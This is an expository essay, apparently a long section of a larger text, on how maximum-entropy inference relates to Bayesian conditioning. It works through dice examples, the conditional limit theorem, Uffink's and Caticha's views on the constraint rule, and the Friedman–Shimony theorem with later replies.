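A prior is often needed for a single outcome, but the concentration result concerns the frequencies in a whole sequence. *Maximum Entropy and Conditional Probability* (Van Campenhout and Cover, 1981) connects the two. Suppose someone throws a fair die n times and reports an average of 4.5. The paper proves that, as n grows, the probabilities for the first throw given this report approach the maximum-entropy distribution with mean 4.5.

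The exact probabilities come from counting sequences. Four throws that average 4.5 must total 18, and 80 sequences do. If the first throw is a six, the other three must total 12, which they can do in 25 ways. If it is a one, they must total 17, which they can do in three ways. The first throw is therefore a six with probability 25/80 and a one with probability 3/80.

| Throws | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
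|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.075 | 0.125 | 0.188 | 0.263 | 0.313 |
| 10 | 0.047 | 0.077 | 0.119 | 0.176 | 0.247 | 0.334 |
| Limit | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

With 100 throws, no probability differs from its limit by as much as 0.002.

The proof begins with the case in which the reported average equals the die's expected value. Learning the average then barely changes the probabilities for the first throw, because the remaining throws can make up the required total about equally easily whatever the first one was. This reasoning fails for a fair die with an average of 4.5, so Van Campenhout and Cover replace the die with one that follows Jaynes's solution, in which the probability of face k is proportional to e^(λk). The replacement multiplies the probability of each sequence by a factor that depends only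 on the sequence's length and total. All the permitted sequences have the same length and total, so their relative probabilities stay the same, and so do the conditional probabilities for the first throw. The new die's expected value is 4.5, so the first case applies and the limit is Jaynes's solution.

The general theorem does not require a fair die. If independent observations come from a distribution g, and the average of some function h(x) is α, then the limit is proportional to

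g(x) e^(λh(x))

with λ set so that the expected value of h is α. Of all the distributions with that expected value, this one has the lowest relative entropy to g. The mathematician Imre Csiszár extended the theorem in 1984 to more general convex constraints and showed that any fixed number of the observations become nearly independent of one another in the limit.

The limit is the ordinary maximum-entropy distribution only if g is uniform. Suppose the die is the loaded one that lands on six half the time. Its expected value is already 4.5, so a report of that average changes nothing in the limit, and the first throw is a six with probability 1/2, compared with 0.347 for a uniform g under the same constraint.

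The theorem also does not apply in some cases. If the only possible values are 0, π and 5, an average of π means that every observation was π, however many there were. For the Cauchy distribution, whose extreme values are so common that it has no expected value, knowing the average makes no difference in the limit.

### The assumption behind the count

Oikonomou and Grünwald stress that their balls-and-bins model involves no probabilities, since they are "simply counting all the possibilities". Their theorem is therefore true of any die, but the step from "most sequences" to "most probably" needs a defence. That step is valid if all sequences are equally probable, which means that the die is fair and the throws are independent.

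Someone who literally believed this would be amazed by an average of 4.5 over 1,000 throws, because a fair die has a less than 1 in 10⁷⁹ chance of producing one. If they had given the loaded die above even a one-in-a-billion chance beforehand, they would now be practically certain that they were throwing it, and would expect about 500 sixes, not 347. The counting argument gives 347 only for someone so certain the die is fair that no average could change their mind.

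A person who is unsure about the die might instead use a uniform prior over all distributions on six faces, as in the "Laplace" estimate. Every set of counts is then equally probable. After 1,000 throws averaging 4.5, the expected share of sixes is about 0.34, almost the same as Jaynes's figure. But the standard deviation of that share is about 0.15, compared with 0.01 when all sequences are equally probable, and more throws with the same average would not reduce it. The concentration therefore depends on the assumption that all sequences are equally probable.

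Frieden (1985), in *Dice, entropy, and likelihood*, calculated two Bayesian answers to Jaynes's die problem: the most probable distribution and the posterior mean. He reported that they depart "radically" from the maximum-entropy solution and are much more probable. Under the uniform prior just described, however, the posterior mean is very close to the maximum-entropy solution. The size of the disagreement therefore depends on the prior over distributions, which the constraint does not provide.

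The assumption of equal probability is secure in problems where someone has made it true. In *Counting Defiers*, Christy and Kowalski (2026) describe a doctor with six patients who smoke. A computer picks three at random to be paid if they quit. Two of those three quit, as does one of the other three. The doctor wants to know how many of the six would quit either way, only if offered payment, only if not offered it, or not at all. The computer was equally likely to pick any of the 20 possible groups of three, so for any proposed answer, the share of those groups that would have led to this result is a true likelihood.

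The table lists the three combinations of patients in which payment would raise the quitting rate from 1/3 to 2/3, as observed. For each one, it also gives the entropy and W, the number of ways to assign that combination's types to the six patients.

| Either way | Only if offered | Only if not offered | Not at all | Entropy (bits) | Likelihood | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.58 | 8/20 | 90 |
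| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.79 | 6/20 | 120 |
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.92 | 12/20 | 15 |

Among these distributions, those with higher entropy have lower likelihood. The result is most probable if there are only two types of patient, with each type split evenly between the two groups.

Wallis's W is the number of ways a combination could have come about. If every assignment of types to patients is equally probable in advance, W acts as a prior weight, not a likelihood. Multiplying W by the likelihood gives 720/20, 720/20 and 180/20, so the combination with the highest likelihood becomes the least probable of the three. The counting argument is therefore about P(D | E), and entropy enters through the prior P(D). The argument does not show that the maximum-entropy distribution makes the evidence most probable.

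### A shortcut or a state of knowledge

In *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* (2006), the statistician Cosma Shalizi argues from these theorems that maximising entropy works as "a short-cut for exact probability calculations under special circumstances", not because of any logic of induction. For the die, the exact calculation is the one used to produce the table of throws. For large samples, maximising entropy gives nearly the same result with much less work, but it leaves out sampling fluctuations.

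Physics often provides the special circumstances. A small part of a gas exchanges energy with the much larger remainder, and the total energy is fixed. If all detailed states of the whole gas are equally probable, the probability of a state of the small part is proportional to the number of states the rest can then occupy, just as the probability of a six depended on the 25 ways to complete the total. This produces an exponential family. The physicist can measure only a few totals, and the postulate of equal probability is part of a successful physical theory. Shalizi points out that a statistician usually has a record of every observation and no comparable reason to treat all sequences as equally probable.

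Jaynes replied that the equal probabilities describe a state of knowledge, and that assigning them does not imply that the die is fair or that the throws are physically unconnected. A person with no reason to expect one sequence more than another should give every sequence the same probability, and can then be wrong about the die without having reasoned badly.

This answers the charge that he was making unsupported claims about dice, but the state of knowledge is peculiar. In the LessWrong discussion of *the zen of maxent as a generalization of bayes updates*, the commenter notes that a robot which gives every sequence of heads and tails the same probability never changes its forecast, however many results it sees. Similarly, someone in this state of knowledge could watch a die land on six 500 times in 1,000 throws and still give the next throw a 1/6 chance of being a six. The probability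 of 0.347 applies to a throw included in the reported average, not to the next one. Most people who know little about a die would expect its past throws to give some guide to future ones, so equal probabilities for sequences describe their ignorance poorly.

Wallis's version avoids this difficulty because his pieces of probability are not throws, so N can be as large as one likes. But it is then less clear why anyone should base their beliefs on the outcome of an imaginary lottery. Giving each piece an equal chance of landing in any box is justified only if the six faces should be treated equally before the constraint is applied. If some boxes were more likely to receive a piece than others, the same procedure would minimise relative entropy to a non-uniform distribution.

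An axiomatic derivation still requires this choice. In *Unification of Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Inference via Plausible Reasoning*, Toda (2011) derives minimum relative entropy, Bayes' rule and maximum likelihood from one set of axioms. Their main requirement is that people change their probabilities as little as their information allows. To also derive Jaynes's rule for priors, Toda has to add Laplace's principle of indifference.

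### Maximum likelihood within an exponential family

The other link with likelihood does not require equally probable sequences. Suppose someone has N independent throws with an average of x̄, and wants to choose among distributions of the same form as Jaynes's solution:

pₖ = e^(λk) / Z(λ)

These candidates assign probabilities directly to the throws, so their marginal likelihood is simply their likelihood. Its logarithm is

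ln L(λ) = N[λx̄ − ln Z(λ)]

The derivative of ln Z(λ) is the expected value of a throw. Setting the derivative of ln L(λ) to zero therefore gives

expected value = x̄

So within this family, the data are most probable under the distribution whose expected value equals the sample average. Under the constraint rule, maximum entropy selects the same distribution. The table shows this for an average of 4.5.

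| λ | Expected value | Loss per throw (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.50 | 2.585 |
| 0.2 | 4.07 | 2.380 |
| 0.371 | 4.50 | 2.328 |
| 0.6 | 4.95 | 2.407 |

The loss is minus the log likelihood per throw, and its minimum is the entropy of Jaynes's distribution. Maximizing entropy among all distributions with the given expected value is the dual of maximizing likelihood among distributions of the exponential form.

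This is not a strong argument for maximum entropy, because the family came from the decision to summarise the throws by their average, not from the data. Suppose the thousand throws consist of 500 sixes and 100 of each other face. Both rules select Jaynes's distribution if the chosen statistic is the average, and the loaded distribution if it is the share of sixes. Each distribution has the highest entropy under its own constraint and the highest likelihood within its own family, but the loaded distribution makes these throws about 10⁵⁰ times as probable as Jaynes's does.

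Likelihood can compare the two families here, but it can't justify stopping at a single statistic. Constraining the frequencies of five faces also fixes the sixth, so the only distribution allowed is the one that matches the observed frequencies exactly. No other distribution gives the throws a higher likelihood, even when the sample is small and those frequencies are largely due to chance. Shalizi points out that, in general, a statistician who keeps the full set of frequencies and maximises entropy gets those frequencies back. Reducing them to an average assumes that the average is sufficient, meaning that no other detail of the sample matters to the choice of distribution once the average is known. That may be a good assumption, but it excludes every model in which those details matter.

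It is also too easy to find a constraint that makes a given distribution the maximum-entropy one. Van Campenhout and Cover note that even the Cauchy distribution has maximum entropy if the expected value of ln(1 + x²) is fixed. Shalizi observes that one can obtain any density f by claiming to constrain the expected value of log f. Someone who uses the rule this way chooses the answer by choosing the constraint. Jaynes's extra constraint for Wolf's die was better motivated, because it corresponded to a likely defect in the die.

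Even the best member of a family may describe the data badly. Shalizi gives the example of random graph models, which assign probabilities to whole networks, such as all the friendships in a class. An exponential family of these models might use the number of friendships and the number of trios who are all friends. He writes that these distributions very commonly have two modes, or peaks, with the expected value in a deeply improbable region between them.

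Suppose a class has 100 possible friendships and 50 actual ones. A fitted model could produce about 10 friendships half the time and about 90 the other half. Its expected number is 50, as the constraint requires, and no other member of the family makes the observed network more probable. But it almost never produces a network with roughly 50 friendships. The expected value is usually close to a typical outcome when a distribution has a single peak, but it can fall between the peaks when there are two. Matching the average can then give a model that rarely produces networks like the observed one.

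## A known expected value and a measured average

The two rules differ first in what counts as evidence. Someone told only that a die averaged 2.5 could treat this figure as a required expected value, as maximum entropy does, or as a result that some dice make more probable than others. We can calculate the effect of this choice exactly for a die with three faces, numbered 1 to 3.

### One report, three answers

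If the die's expected value is 2.5 and t is the probability of a one, the probabilities of the three faces must be

(t, 0.5 − 2t, 0.5 + t)

with t between 0 and 0.25. The permitted dice therefore form a straight line, from (0, 0.5, 0.5) to (0.25, 0, 0.75).

In the maximum-entropy solution, neighbouring probabilities have a constant ratio r, the positive root of r² − r − 3 = 0. This root is about 2.303, which gives probabilities of about 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616.

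The "Laplace" estimate instead starts with a flat prior over all possible dice and averages over the permitted ones. This gives the line's midpoint, (0.125, 0.250, 0.625).

The die that makes the report most probable is (0, 0.5, 0.5), which never shows a one. Every die on the line produces averages centred on 2.5, but the averages vary less when the die's variance is smaller. That variance is 0.25 + 2t, which is smallest when t is zero.

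Suppose the average of 10,000 independent throws is reported to be within 0.001 of 2.5. The table gives the probability of an average in this range, using the normal approximation, and the probability of an average of exactly 2.5.

| Die | Variance | Within 0.001 of 2.5 | Exactly 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.0080 |
| (0.116, 0.268, 0.616) | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.0057 |
| (0.25, 0, 0.75) | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.0092 |

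Adding up the probabilities of the individual totals instead of using the approximation raises each figure in the third column by less than 0.01 and leaves their order unchanged. The order does change if the average is exactly 2.5. The die with no twos shows only odd numbers, so 10,000 throws always have an even total. Its probability is therefore spread over half as many totals, which makes each of them more probable. This advantage depends on the die never showing a two. If a similar die with the same expected value shows a two once in every hundred throws, the probability of an average of exactly 2.5 falls to 0.0046.

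An exact average may also be impossible, as it is here for any odd number of throws. *De Finetti + Sanov = Bayes* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2025) uses a range of averages partly for this reason. A range is also more realistic, because people usually round the averages they report.

All these calculations assume independent throws. Without that assumption, one could make the report certain by supposing that the die alternates between two and three. Finding the distribution that makes the evidence most probable therefore requires limiting the candidates, as in the school example.

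### Why a flat prior does not favour a small variance

Polson and Zantedeschi prove that in large samples the flat-prior answer does not move towards (0, 0.5, 0.5), even though dice with a small variance make the report more probable. The result assumes that the prior is smooth near the line.

This is because a reported average close to 2.5 does not rule out a die with an expected value of 2.51, and the flat prior includes such dice. This table shows the probability of the same report for dice with slightly different expected values.

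| Expected value | Smallest variance | Maximum entropy | Largest variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 2.51 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 2.52 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.006 |

Dice with a small variance fit the report better when their expected value is 2.5, but their fit worsens faster as the expected value moves away from 2.5. The probability of the report, plotted against the expected value, is a bell curve whose height is inversely proportional to the die's standard deviation and whose width is proportional to it. The area under the curve is therefore the same for any standard deviation, and the preference for a small variance disappears.

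This explanation works only if there are other dice with nearby probabilities. If a bag contains only the three dice in the first table and someone draws one at random, a report that its measured average is within 0.001 of 2.5 raises the probability that it is (0, 0.5, 0.5) from 0.33 to 0.43.

The preference also remains when someone has both kinds of information. Suppose the manufacturer guarantees that the expected value is exactly 2.5, and 10,000 throws then average within 0.001 of 2.5. The average adds nothing to what the person knew about the expected value, but its closeness to 2.5 is evidence of a small variance. With a flat prior along the line, the probabilities for the next throw become about 0.114, 0.272 and 0.614.

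### Priors that lead to the maximum-entropy answer

A flat prior over dice is only one choice. Porta Mana (2017), in *Maximum-entropy from the probability calculus*, describes priors that make the maximum-entropy answer an approximation to ordinary conditioning. In the simplest version, the prior density of a die with probabilities q is proportional to

e^(L H(q))

where H is entropy in natural units and L measures how strongly the prior favours dice that are close to fair. If L is large and the number of throws N is much larger still, the probabilities for the next throw approach the maximum-entropy solution. If L is much larger than N, the average has almost no effect, and each face of the three-sided die keeps a probability of about 1/3.

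L does not need to be very large for this die. When L is zero, the prior is flat, and the probability of a one after a long record averaging 2.5 is 0.125. When L is 10, the probability is 0.116, which agrees with maximum entropy to three decimal places. This second prior gives the fair die about seven times the density of the midpoint die, but it still leaves room for doubt, because the standard deviation of the probability of a one is about 0.05. A person can therefore reach the maximum-entropy forecast without the certainty that the counting argument required about the die being fair. *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* (2024) also treats maximum entropy as a special case of Bayesian inference with a prior that favours entropy, and allows constraints to hold exactly or within a tolerance.

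Polson and Zantedeschi distinguish two general cases. In the first, at least one die in the prior has an expected value equal to the measured average. A long record then rules out the dice with other expected values and, in the limit, has no further effect. The flat-prior answer is an example. In the second case, no die in the prior has that expected value, and the exponential form appears instead. This happens when someone is certain that the die is fair.

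The average can include future throws. In one example, a coin lands heads 20% of the time, but a condition requires a long run of tosses to average about 0.8, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. Given that condition, any toss in the run has a probability of heads of about 0.8, whether or not it has happened yet. A quota for a whole batch could impose this kind of condition.

### Uffink's criticism of the constraint rule

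In *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, Uffink (1996) argued that Jaynes had not satisfactorily justified the usual constraint rule, and that other ways of turning data into constraints lead to very different probabilities. He investigated several alternatives.

The choice can matter considerably. Suppose 100 throws of the three-sided die average 2.5. The standard error is about 0.07, so a cautious person might require only that the expected value be between 2.36 and 2.64. Maximum entropy then selects 2.36, the permitted value closest to that of a fair die, and gives probabilities of about 0.17, 0.30 and 0.53 for one, two and three. The probability of a one is nearly 50% higher than under the usual rule, which sets the expected value to 2.5. This is an odd way to allow for error, because the answer always lies at the edge of the range and so depends on how wide a range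 the person chose.

A person could also constrain a different statistic. In *The Principle of Maximum Entropy*, a LessWrong discussion of Uffink's papers, one participant imagined 100 throws of an ordinary die in which 40 landed on one or two. If that share is the only constraint, one and two each get a probability of 0.20 and the other faces get 0.15 each. The participant contrasted this with constraining the average to 4.5. The same throws could not have produced that average, since with 40 throws of two or less it can be at most 4.4, but the choice of statistic does affect the result. Another participant replied that maximum entropy is right for whatever statistics one really knows, but that knowing them is difficult. This reply supports the maximisation but not the constraint rule, because a sample does not reveal any expected value exactly.

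Conditioning avoids the constraint rule. Van Enk (2014), in *The Brandeis Dice Problem & Statistical Mechanics*, agrees with Uffink and the philosopher Brian Skyrms that Jaynes's die problem doesn't require us to treat the average as a constraint. He considers it more natural, and even mandatory, for a Bayesian to start with a prior over dice and update it.

With a flat prior, this has the same effect as adding one imaginary throw of each face to the record. If N throws of the three-sided die average 2.5, the expected value of the next throw is

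(2.5N + 6) / (N + 3)

This expected value is 2.2 after two throws and about 2.49 after 100. The constraint rule gives 2.5 in both cases. For a long record, the two methods give nearly the same expected value but still give different probabilities for the faces.

### Caticha's four kinds of constraint

Ariel Caticha accepts that the constraint rule can mislead people, but he blames how they use maximum entropy. In *Entropic Inference* (2012), he writes that sample averages are data, whereas "Expected values are not experimental data". He explains when an expected value can be a constraint by asking whether we know that the quantity is relevant to the problem and whether we know its expected value.

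| Kind | Is it known to be relevant? | Is its expected value known? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Impose the constraint |
| B | Yes | No | Impose it with an unknown value, then estimate the value |
| C | No | Yes | Impose it, but without assuming that the predictions will be good |
| D | No | No | Ignore it |

Even a constraint of kind A guarantees reliable predictions only if it belongs to a set of constraints that includes everything relevant. Caticha thinks kind B is the most common in physics. A physicist rarely knows the expected energy of a gas, but knows from the theory of heat that energy is the relevant quantity. The exponential form follows from this, and the physicist can find its unknown parameter with a thermometer.

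Someone who has only a list of results has a constraint of kind D. The list determines the average of the results, as well as the averages of their squares, their cubes and any other function of them, but it doesn't show which of these averages to use. Caticha concludes that maximum entropy gives no answer in this situation, rather than a wrong one. He makes an exception for questions about a particular quantity, because the expected value of that quantity must be relevant to them, though other constraints may also be needed.

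If the average is known to be relevant, the sample can help to estimate the expected value. Let p(λ) be a prior for the parameter in the exponential form. At the most probable value of λ, the expected value F satisfies

F = x̄ + (1/N) × d log p(λ)/dλ

where x̄ is the sample average. The second term shrinks as the number of throws grows, but it can matter in a small sample. If p(λ) is a standard normal distribution and the average is 2.5, F is about 2.28 after two throws and 2.49 after 100.

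Caticha makes the same objection to Jaynes's argument for the constraint rule. That argument used maximum likelihood within the exponential family, so it left out the prior for λ. Caticha calls the conclusion "doubly wrong" because the rule requires both a relevant quantity and a prior whose effect is negligible.

Caticha uses the three-sided die to show what happens when people confuse kinds B and D. A person who knows nothing about the die gives each face a probability of 1/3. But suppose they reason that the die must have some expected value, find the maximum-entropy distribution for each possible value, and average the results, treating every expected value from 1 to 3 as equally probable. The probabilities become about 0.38, 0.24 and 0.38, so a person who claimed to know nothing now expects fewer twos than ones or threes. The mistake is to treat the expected value as relevant without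 any reason. If they had renumbered the faces before starting, they would have expected a different face to come up least often. Caticha presents this as his answer to a paradox due to Friedman and Shimony.

His reply makes maximum entropy more defensible by limiting when people can use it. He also concedes much of Uffink's criticism, because someone who has only an average must show that it is the right summary before applying the rule. An engineer might have reason to think that a certain defect in a die shifts probability steadily from low faces to high ones, but an average of 2.5 doesn't by itself justify that assumption.

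### Arguments about the die on LessWrong

The same confusions recur in LessWrong discussions of several versions of the die. In one exchange, a reader objected to a post on maximum entropy, calculating the flat-prior answer as (1/8, 2/8, 5/8) and pointing out that these probabilities do not rise by a constant ratio. The poster replied that the two methods use different information. Using the flat prior assumes that the die has unknown physical weights, whereas the poster had only meant to describe probabilities for three outcomes. The poster added that maximum entropy would give the reader's answer if applied to the weights.

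This is correct if every die must have an expected value of 2.5. But van Enk also considers a weaker constraint, which requires only that the dice's expected values average 2.5. Maximising entropy over dice then gives each die a density that rises exponentially with its expected value. For the three-sided die, the resulting probabilities are about 0.132, 0.236 and 0.632, which match neither of the competing answers. Anyone claiming that maximum entropy and conditioning agree when both use the same information must therefore specify what the probabilities describe and what the constraint applies to.

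Equal probabilities for the faces do not imply certainty that the die is fair, though participants in the same discussion also disagreed about this. Someone who is certain that the die always lands on the same face, but has no idea which, also gives each face a probability of 1/3 on the first throw. After seeing a two, this person is certain that the next throw will be a two, whereas someone certain that the die is fair still gives it 1/3.

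Van Enk makes a similar point about bets on more than one throw. Under the flat prior restricted to an expected value of 2.5, the probability of a two on the next throw is 1/4. But the die's true probability of a two could be anything from 0 to 1/2, so the probability of two twos in a row is 1/12, not 1/16. Jaynes acknowledged that his solution covers only one throw and cannot determine the probability of such a pair.

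Another exchange concerned an ordinary die that averages 3.5 over a billion throws. Maximum entropy makes all six faces equally probable. One participant claimed that a Bayesian who starts with a prior over all dice moves further from this answer as the throws increase, because a die that favours threes and fours makes an average of 3.5 more probable than a fair die does. Another participant suspected that this result, which came from Uffink's paper, was due to a bug in a computer program.

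Van Enk settles the numerical question by deriving a formula for the limit of many throws. With a flat prior, the probabilities are 0.141 each for a one and a six, 0.166 each for a two and a five, and 0.193 each for a three and a four. So the departure from equal probabilities is real, but it approaches a limit as the number of throws grows.

A three-sided die with an expected value of 2 has probabilities (t, 1 − 2t, t), where t can be anything from 0 to 1/2. A one can have a probability of at most 1/2, since a three must balance it, while a two can have any probability up to 1. Averaging over the permitted dice gives (0.25, 0.5, 0.25). This result comes from the shape of the permitted set and the choice of a flat prior over it. A preference for small variance doesn't explain it for large samples, because nearby dice cancel that preference.

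The participants also argued about which dice make an average of 3.5 most probable, and one changed sides after realising that the answer depends on how precisely the average is reported. An average of exactly 3.5 is as probable with a die that shows only threes and fours as with one that shows only ones and sixes, if each die's two faces are equally likely, because in both cases the two faces must come up equally often. But an average within 0.001 of 3.5 over 10,000 throws is about four times as probable with threes and fours.

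### When the expected value is uncertain

A person may have good reason to think that the average is the relevant quantity without knowing its expected value. The natural response is to put a prior on the expected value and use it to weight an average of the corresponding maximum-entropy distributions, which is a form of hierarchical Bayes. The resulting mixture usually lacks the exponential form, so it may seem unrelated to maximum entropy.

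*Bayesian Hierarchical Models and the Maximum Entropy Principle* (Brewer, 2026) shows that the mixture still has the highest entropy relative to the starting distribution, but under a constraint that specifies the whole probability distribution of the average instead of only its expected value.

The proof is short. For a set of throws x with average T, each exponential distribution depends on x only through T. Averaging over λ preserves this property, so the mixture has the form

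p(x) ∝ π(x) g(T)

where π is the starting distribution and g is some function. The probability of each possible value of T is the expected value of an indicator, a quantity that equals one when T takes that value and zero otherwise. Fixing these probabilities is therefore a set of ordinary expected-value constraints, and their maximum-entropy solution has the same form as the mixture.

For example, suppose someone is about to throw the three-sided die twice and thinks its expected value is equally likely to be 1.5 or 2.5. The table compares the mixture of the two maximum-entropy dice with a uniform distribution over the nine possible sequences.

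| Total of two throws | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over sequences | 0.111 | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.111 |
| Mixture | 0.197 | 0.196 | 0.215 | 0.196 | 0.197 |

The mixture gives the same probability to all sequences with the same total. For example, the sequences 1–3, 2–2 and 3–1, which total four, each have a probability of 0.072. Among distributions over the nine sequences with the same probabilities for the totals, the mixture has the highest entropy. Unlike a uniform distribution over sequences, it also lets the person learn from experience. If the first throw is a three, the probability of a three on the second rises from 0.37 to 0.54.

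Brewer's example has 100 unknown positive quantities, each with a flat prior from 0 to 100. Together, these priors imply a probability of about 95% that the average of the quantities is between 44 and 56, even though each prior looks uninformative. Someone who didn't mean to claim this can instead give the quantities exponential distributions with an unknown mean, and use a flat prior from −5 to 5 for the logarithm of that mean. The implied prior for the average is then much wider.

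Brewer's result clarifies what a hierarchical prior assumes, but someone still has to choose the distribution of the average, usually indirectly through the prior for the unknown mean. The result also does not justify treating the average as sufficient. If the three-sided die lands on two 500 times and on three 500 times, a mixture of exponential distributions still assigns a probability of about 0.116 to a one on the next throw, while a flat prior over all dice assigns about 0.001.

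## Whether maximum entropy agrees with Bayesian conditioning

If a person learns that an event has occurred, minimising relative entropy and conditioning give the same answer. If they learn an expected value, the two methods can agree in every case only if the person was already certain what the value would be. Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony published the first version of this result in 1971, and philosophers still disagree about how much it matters.

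### Learning that an event occurred

Suppose a person with distribution q learns that an event E has occurred. Their new distribution p must give E a probability of 1, and the maximum-entropy rule selects the permitted p with the lowest relative entropy to q. For any outcome x in E, q(x) equals q(E) times q(x|E), so

D(p‖q) = D(p‖q(·|E)) − log q(E)

The last term is the same for every permitted p. The other term is zero if p equals q(·|E), the result of conditioning, and positive otherwise, so the rule selects q(·|E). For example, someone who learns that a fair die landed on an odd number assigns a probability of 1/3 to each of one, three and five.

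Caticha and Giffin credit the derivation of Bayes' rule from relative entropy to Williams (1980). Their own version treats an unknown parameter θ and the data x together. The relative entropy of the joint distribution splits into two parts:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)] + Σ p(x) D(p(θ|x)‖q(θ|x))

Observing the data fixes p(x), which fixes the first sum. The second sum is zero if p(θ|x) equals the ordinary posterior, q(θ|x). In the factory example, θ is the machine and x is whether the item is faulty. An inspector who minimises relative entropy after finding a fault therefore gives the third machine a probability of 0.60, as before.

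The same formula applies to uncertain observations. Suppose the inspector sees the item in poor light and is only 70% sure that it is faulty. The third machine's probability is 0.60 if the item is faulty and 0.497 if it is sound, so its overall probability is 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.497, or about 0.57. Philosophers call this Jeffrey conditioning, after Richard Jeffrey, whose example was a colour seen in dim light.

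Caticha's *Information and Entropy* (2007) concludes that Bayes' rule and Jaynes's maximum entropy are special cases of a single method. *Generalized Galilean Transformations and the Measurement Problem in the Entropic Dynamics Approach* (2011), a work on quantum theory, calls this method the only rule for updating probabilities.

The derivation is correct, but it gives little independent support to either method. One of Caticha's axioms is that people should keep their relative probabilities within any region that the new information doesn't concern. Learning that E occurred gives no reason to change the relative probabilities of outcomes inside E, so this axiom leads to conditioning almost immediately. The rival entropies that Caticha and Giffin reject also reduce to conditioning in this case, so agreement about events doesn't settle how a person should use an expected value.

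### The Friedman–Shimony theorem

Suppose someone gives each face of a die a probability of 1/6 and is about to learn the expected value of a roll. Suppose also that they will condition on what they learn, and that this will always give the maximum-entropy distribution. To condition on an expected value, they must treat learning it as an event with its own probability, in a larger space than the six faces.

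By the law of total probability, their current probability for each face must equal the average of the probabilities they might end up with, weighted by how likely they are to learn each value. If the average were higher than 1/6, they would expect to raise their probability, and so should already have raised it.

The maximum-entropy distributions make this impossible to satisfy, except in one case. In each of them, neighbouring faces have a constant ratio r, so

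p₁ + p₆ − p₃ − p₄ = p₁(1 − r²)(1 − r³)

The two brackets are both negative when r is above 1 and both positive when r is below 1, so their product is positive unless r is 1. When the expected value is 1 or 6, the left-hand side equals 1. So a person who learns any expected value other than 3.5 will think a one or a six more probable than a three or a four.

| Expected value learned | Probability of one or six | Probability of three or four |
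|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.350 | 0.320 |
| 2.5 or 4.5 | 0.402 | 0.280 |
| 2 or 5 | 0.499 | 0.208 |

Under the uniform prior the two pairs are equally probable, so the difference between their probabilities must average zero. Since this difference is never negative, it must be zero with probability 1. The person must therefore give probability 1 to learning that the expected value is 3.5.

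Gaifman and Vasudevan (2012), in *Deceptive updating and minimal information methods*, note that Friedman and Shimony's proof required one outcome to equal the average of all the outcomes. A three-sided die meets this requirement because its faces average 2, but an ordinary die doesn't because its faces average 3.5. In 1973 Shimony proved the result without this requirement for any quantity with at least three different values. With only two outcomes there is no conflict, because the expected value determines both probabilities.

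Caticha's calculation for the three-sided die involves the same conflict but starts from different assumptions. It uses maximum entropy and treats every possible expected value as equally probable, and the resulting prior is not uniform.

### Hobson, Skyrms and Seidenfeld

One response is to deny that learning an expected value is an event with a probability. Friedman and Shimony thought this defence promising, though they wanted a general account of which propositions have probabilities. Jaynes replied that their proposition about a future expected value obviously had no well-defined probability. He held that a claim about a distribution can serve as a constraint but can't be conditioned on, because it isn't a claim about any event in the space.

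This avoids the theorem by giving up the assumption that the person conditions. The position is consistent, but anyone who holds it can't also defend maximum entropy as a form of conditioning.

Arthur Hobson (1972) accepted the result but denied that it was harmful, as Yu (2025) recounts in *Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Conditioning Under Extended Space*. Hobson admitted that it seems absurd for a mere description of an experiment to settle its long-run average. But he regarded 3.5 as an inductive prediction, the best available from the data, which could be wrong even if it had probability 1. Someone who made this prediction could still learn that the average was different.

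Brian Skyrms (1985) proposed a probability space in which conditioning does give the maximum-entropy answer. Its points are long sequences of die throws, all equally probable. A person who learns that the expected value is 5 discards the sequences whose averages are not close to 5. By the conditional limit theorem, as the sequences get longer, the probabilities for faces one to six then approach the maximum-entropy distribution, which is about 0.021, 0.039, 0.072, 0.136, 0.255 and 0.478.

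Teddy Seidenfeld (1986) objected that the agreement depends on a degenerate model, one that puts all its probability on a single value. Treating all sequences of rolls as equally probable, as the counting argument does, amounts to assuming a fair die, so nearly all long sequences average close to 3.5. Skyrms's construction works only for someone who was practically certain of the expected value before learning it, as the theorem requires.

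### Yu's defence of the larger space

Yu defends Skyrms by distinguishing two ways of understanding this certainty. Yu agrees that it would be absurd to be sure that the expected value will be exactly 3.5, but thinks it reasonable to give probability 1 to averages very close to 3.5 while still regarding other averages as possible.

An event with probability 1 need not be logically necessary. If someone picks a point at random on a line segment, the probability that it isn't the midpoint is 1, even though the midpoint could be picked. Yu's explanation of this is faulty because Yu describes the space of infinite sequences as countable and denies that a uniform measure on it is a probability measure. There are uncountably many infinite sequences of throws, and treating every throw as independent and fair defines an ordinary probability distribution over them.

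That mistake is easy to repair, but a more serious problem remains. The person's beliefs are just as extreme even if other averages are logically possible. For a long enough sequence of rolls, they should be willing to risk their house to win a penny on the average being within 0.01 of 3.5. Under a flat prior over all dice, the probability that a die's expected value is that close to 3.5 is only about 1.2%. Someone who knows nothing about a die has no reason to accept the bet, whether or not they call their belief certain.

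Infinite sequences also pose a problem because conditioning normally means dividing by the probability of what the person learned, which can be zero. Skyrms's method therefore has to use finite sequences and a small tolerance, then take the limit. Before the limit, an average near 5 is extremely improbable but not impossible, so conditioning works. Hobson and Yu are therefore right that a person with these beliefs can still respond to surprising information.

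Yu argues more generally that three things restrict one another: the prior over the faces, the rule for updating on an expected value, and the prior over which expected value the person will learn. Fixing two of them limits the third. For example, the flat prior over all dice implies a bell-shaped distribution for the expected value, with a standard deviation of about 0.65. In Yu's view, a distribution concentrated at one point is just another such restriction, so critics must either accept it or reject every enlargement of the space. Rejecting them all would leave Bayesians unable to deal with information about expected values.

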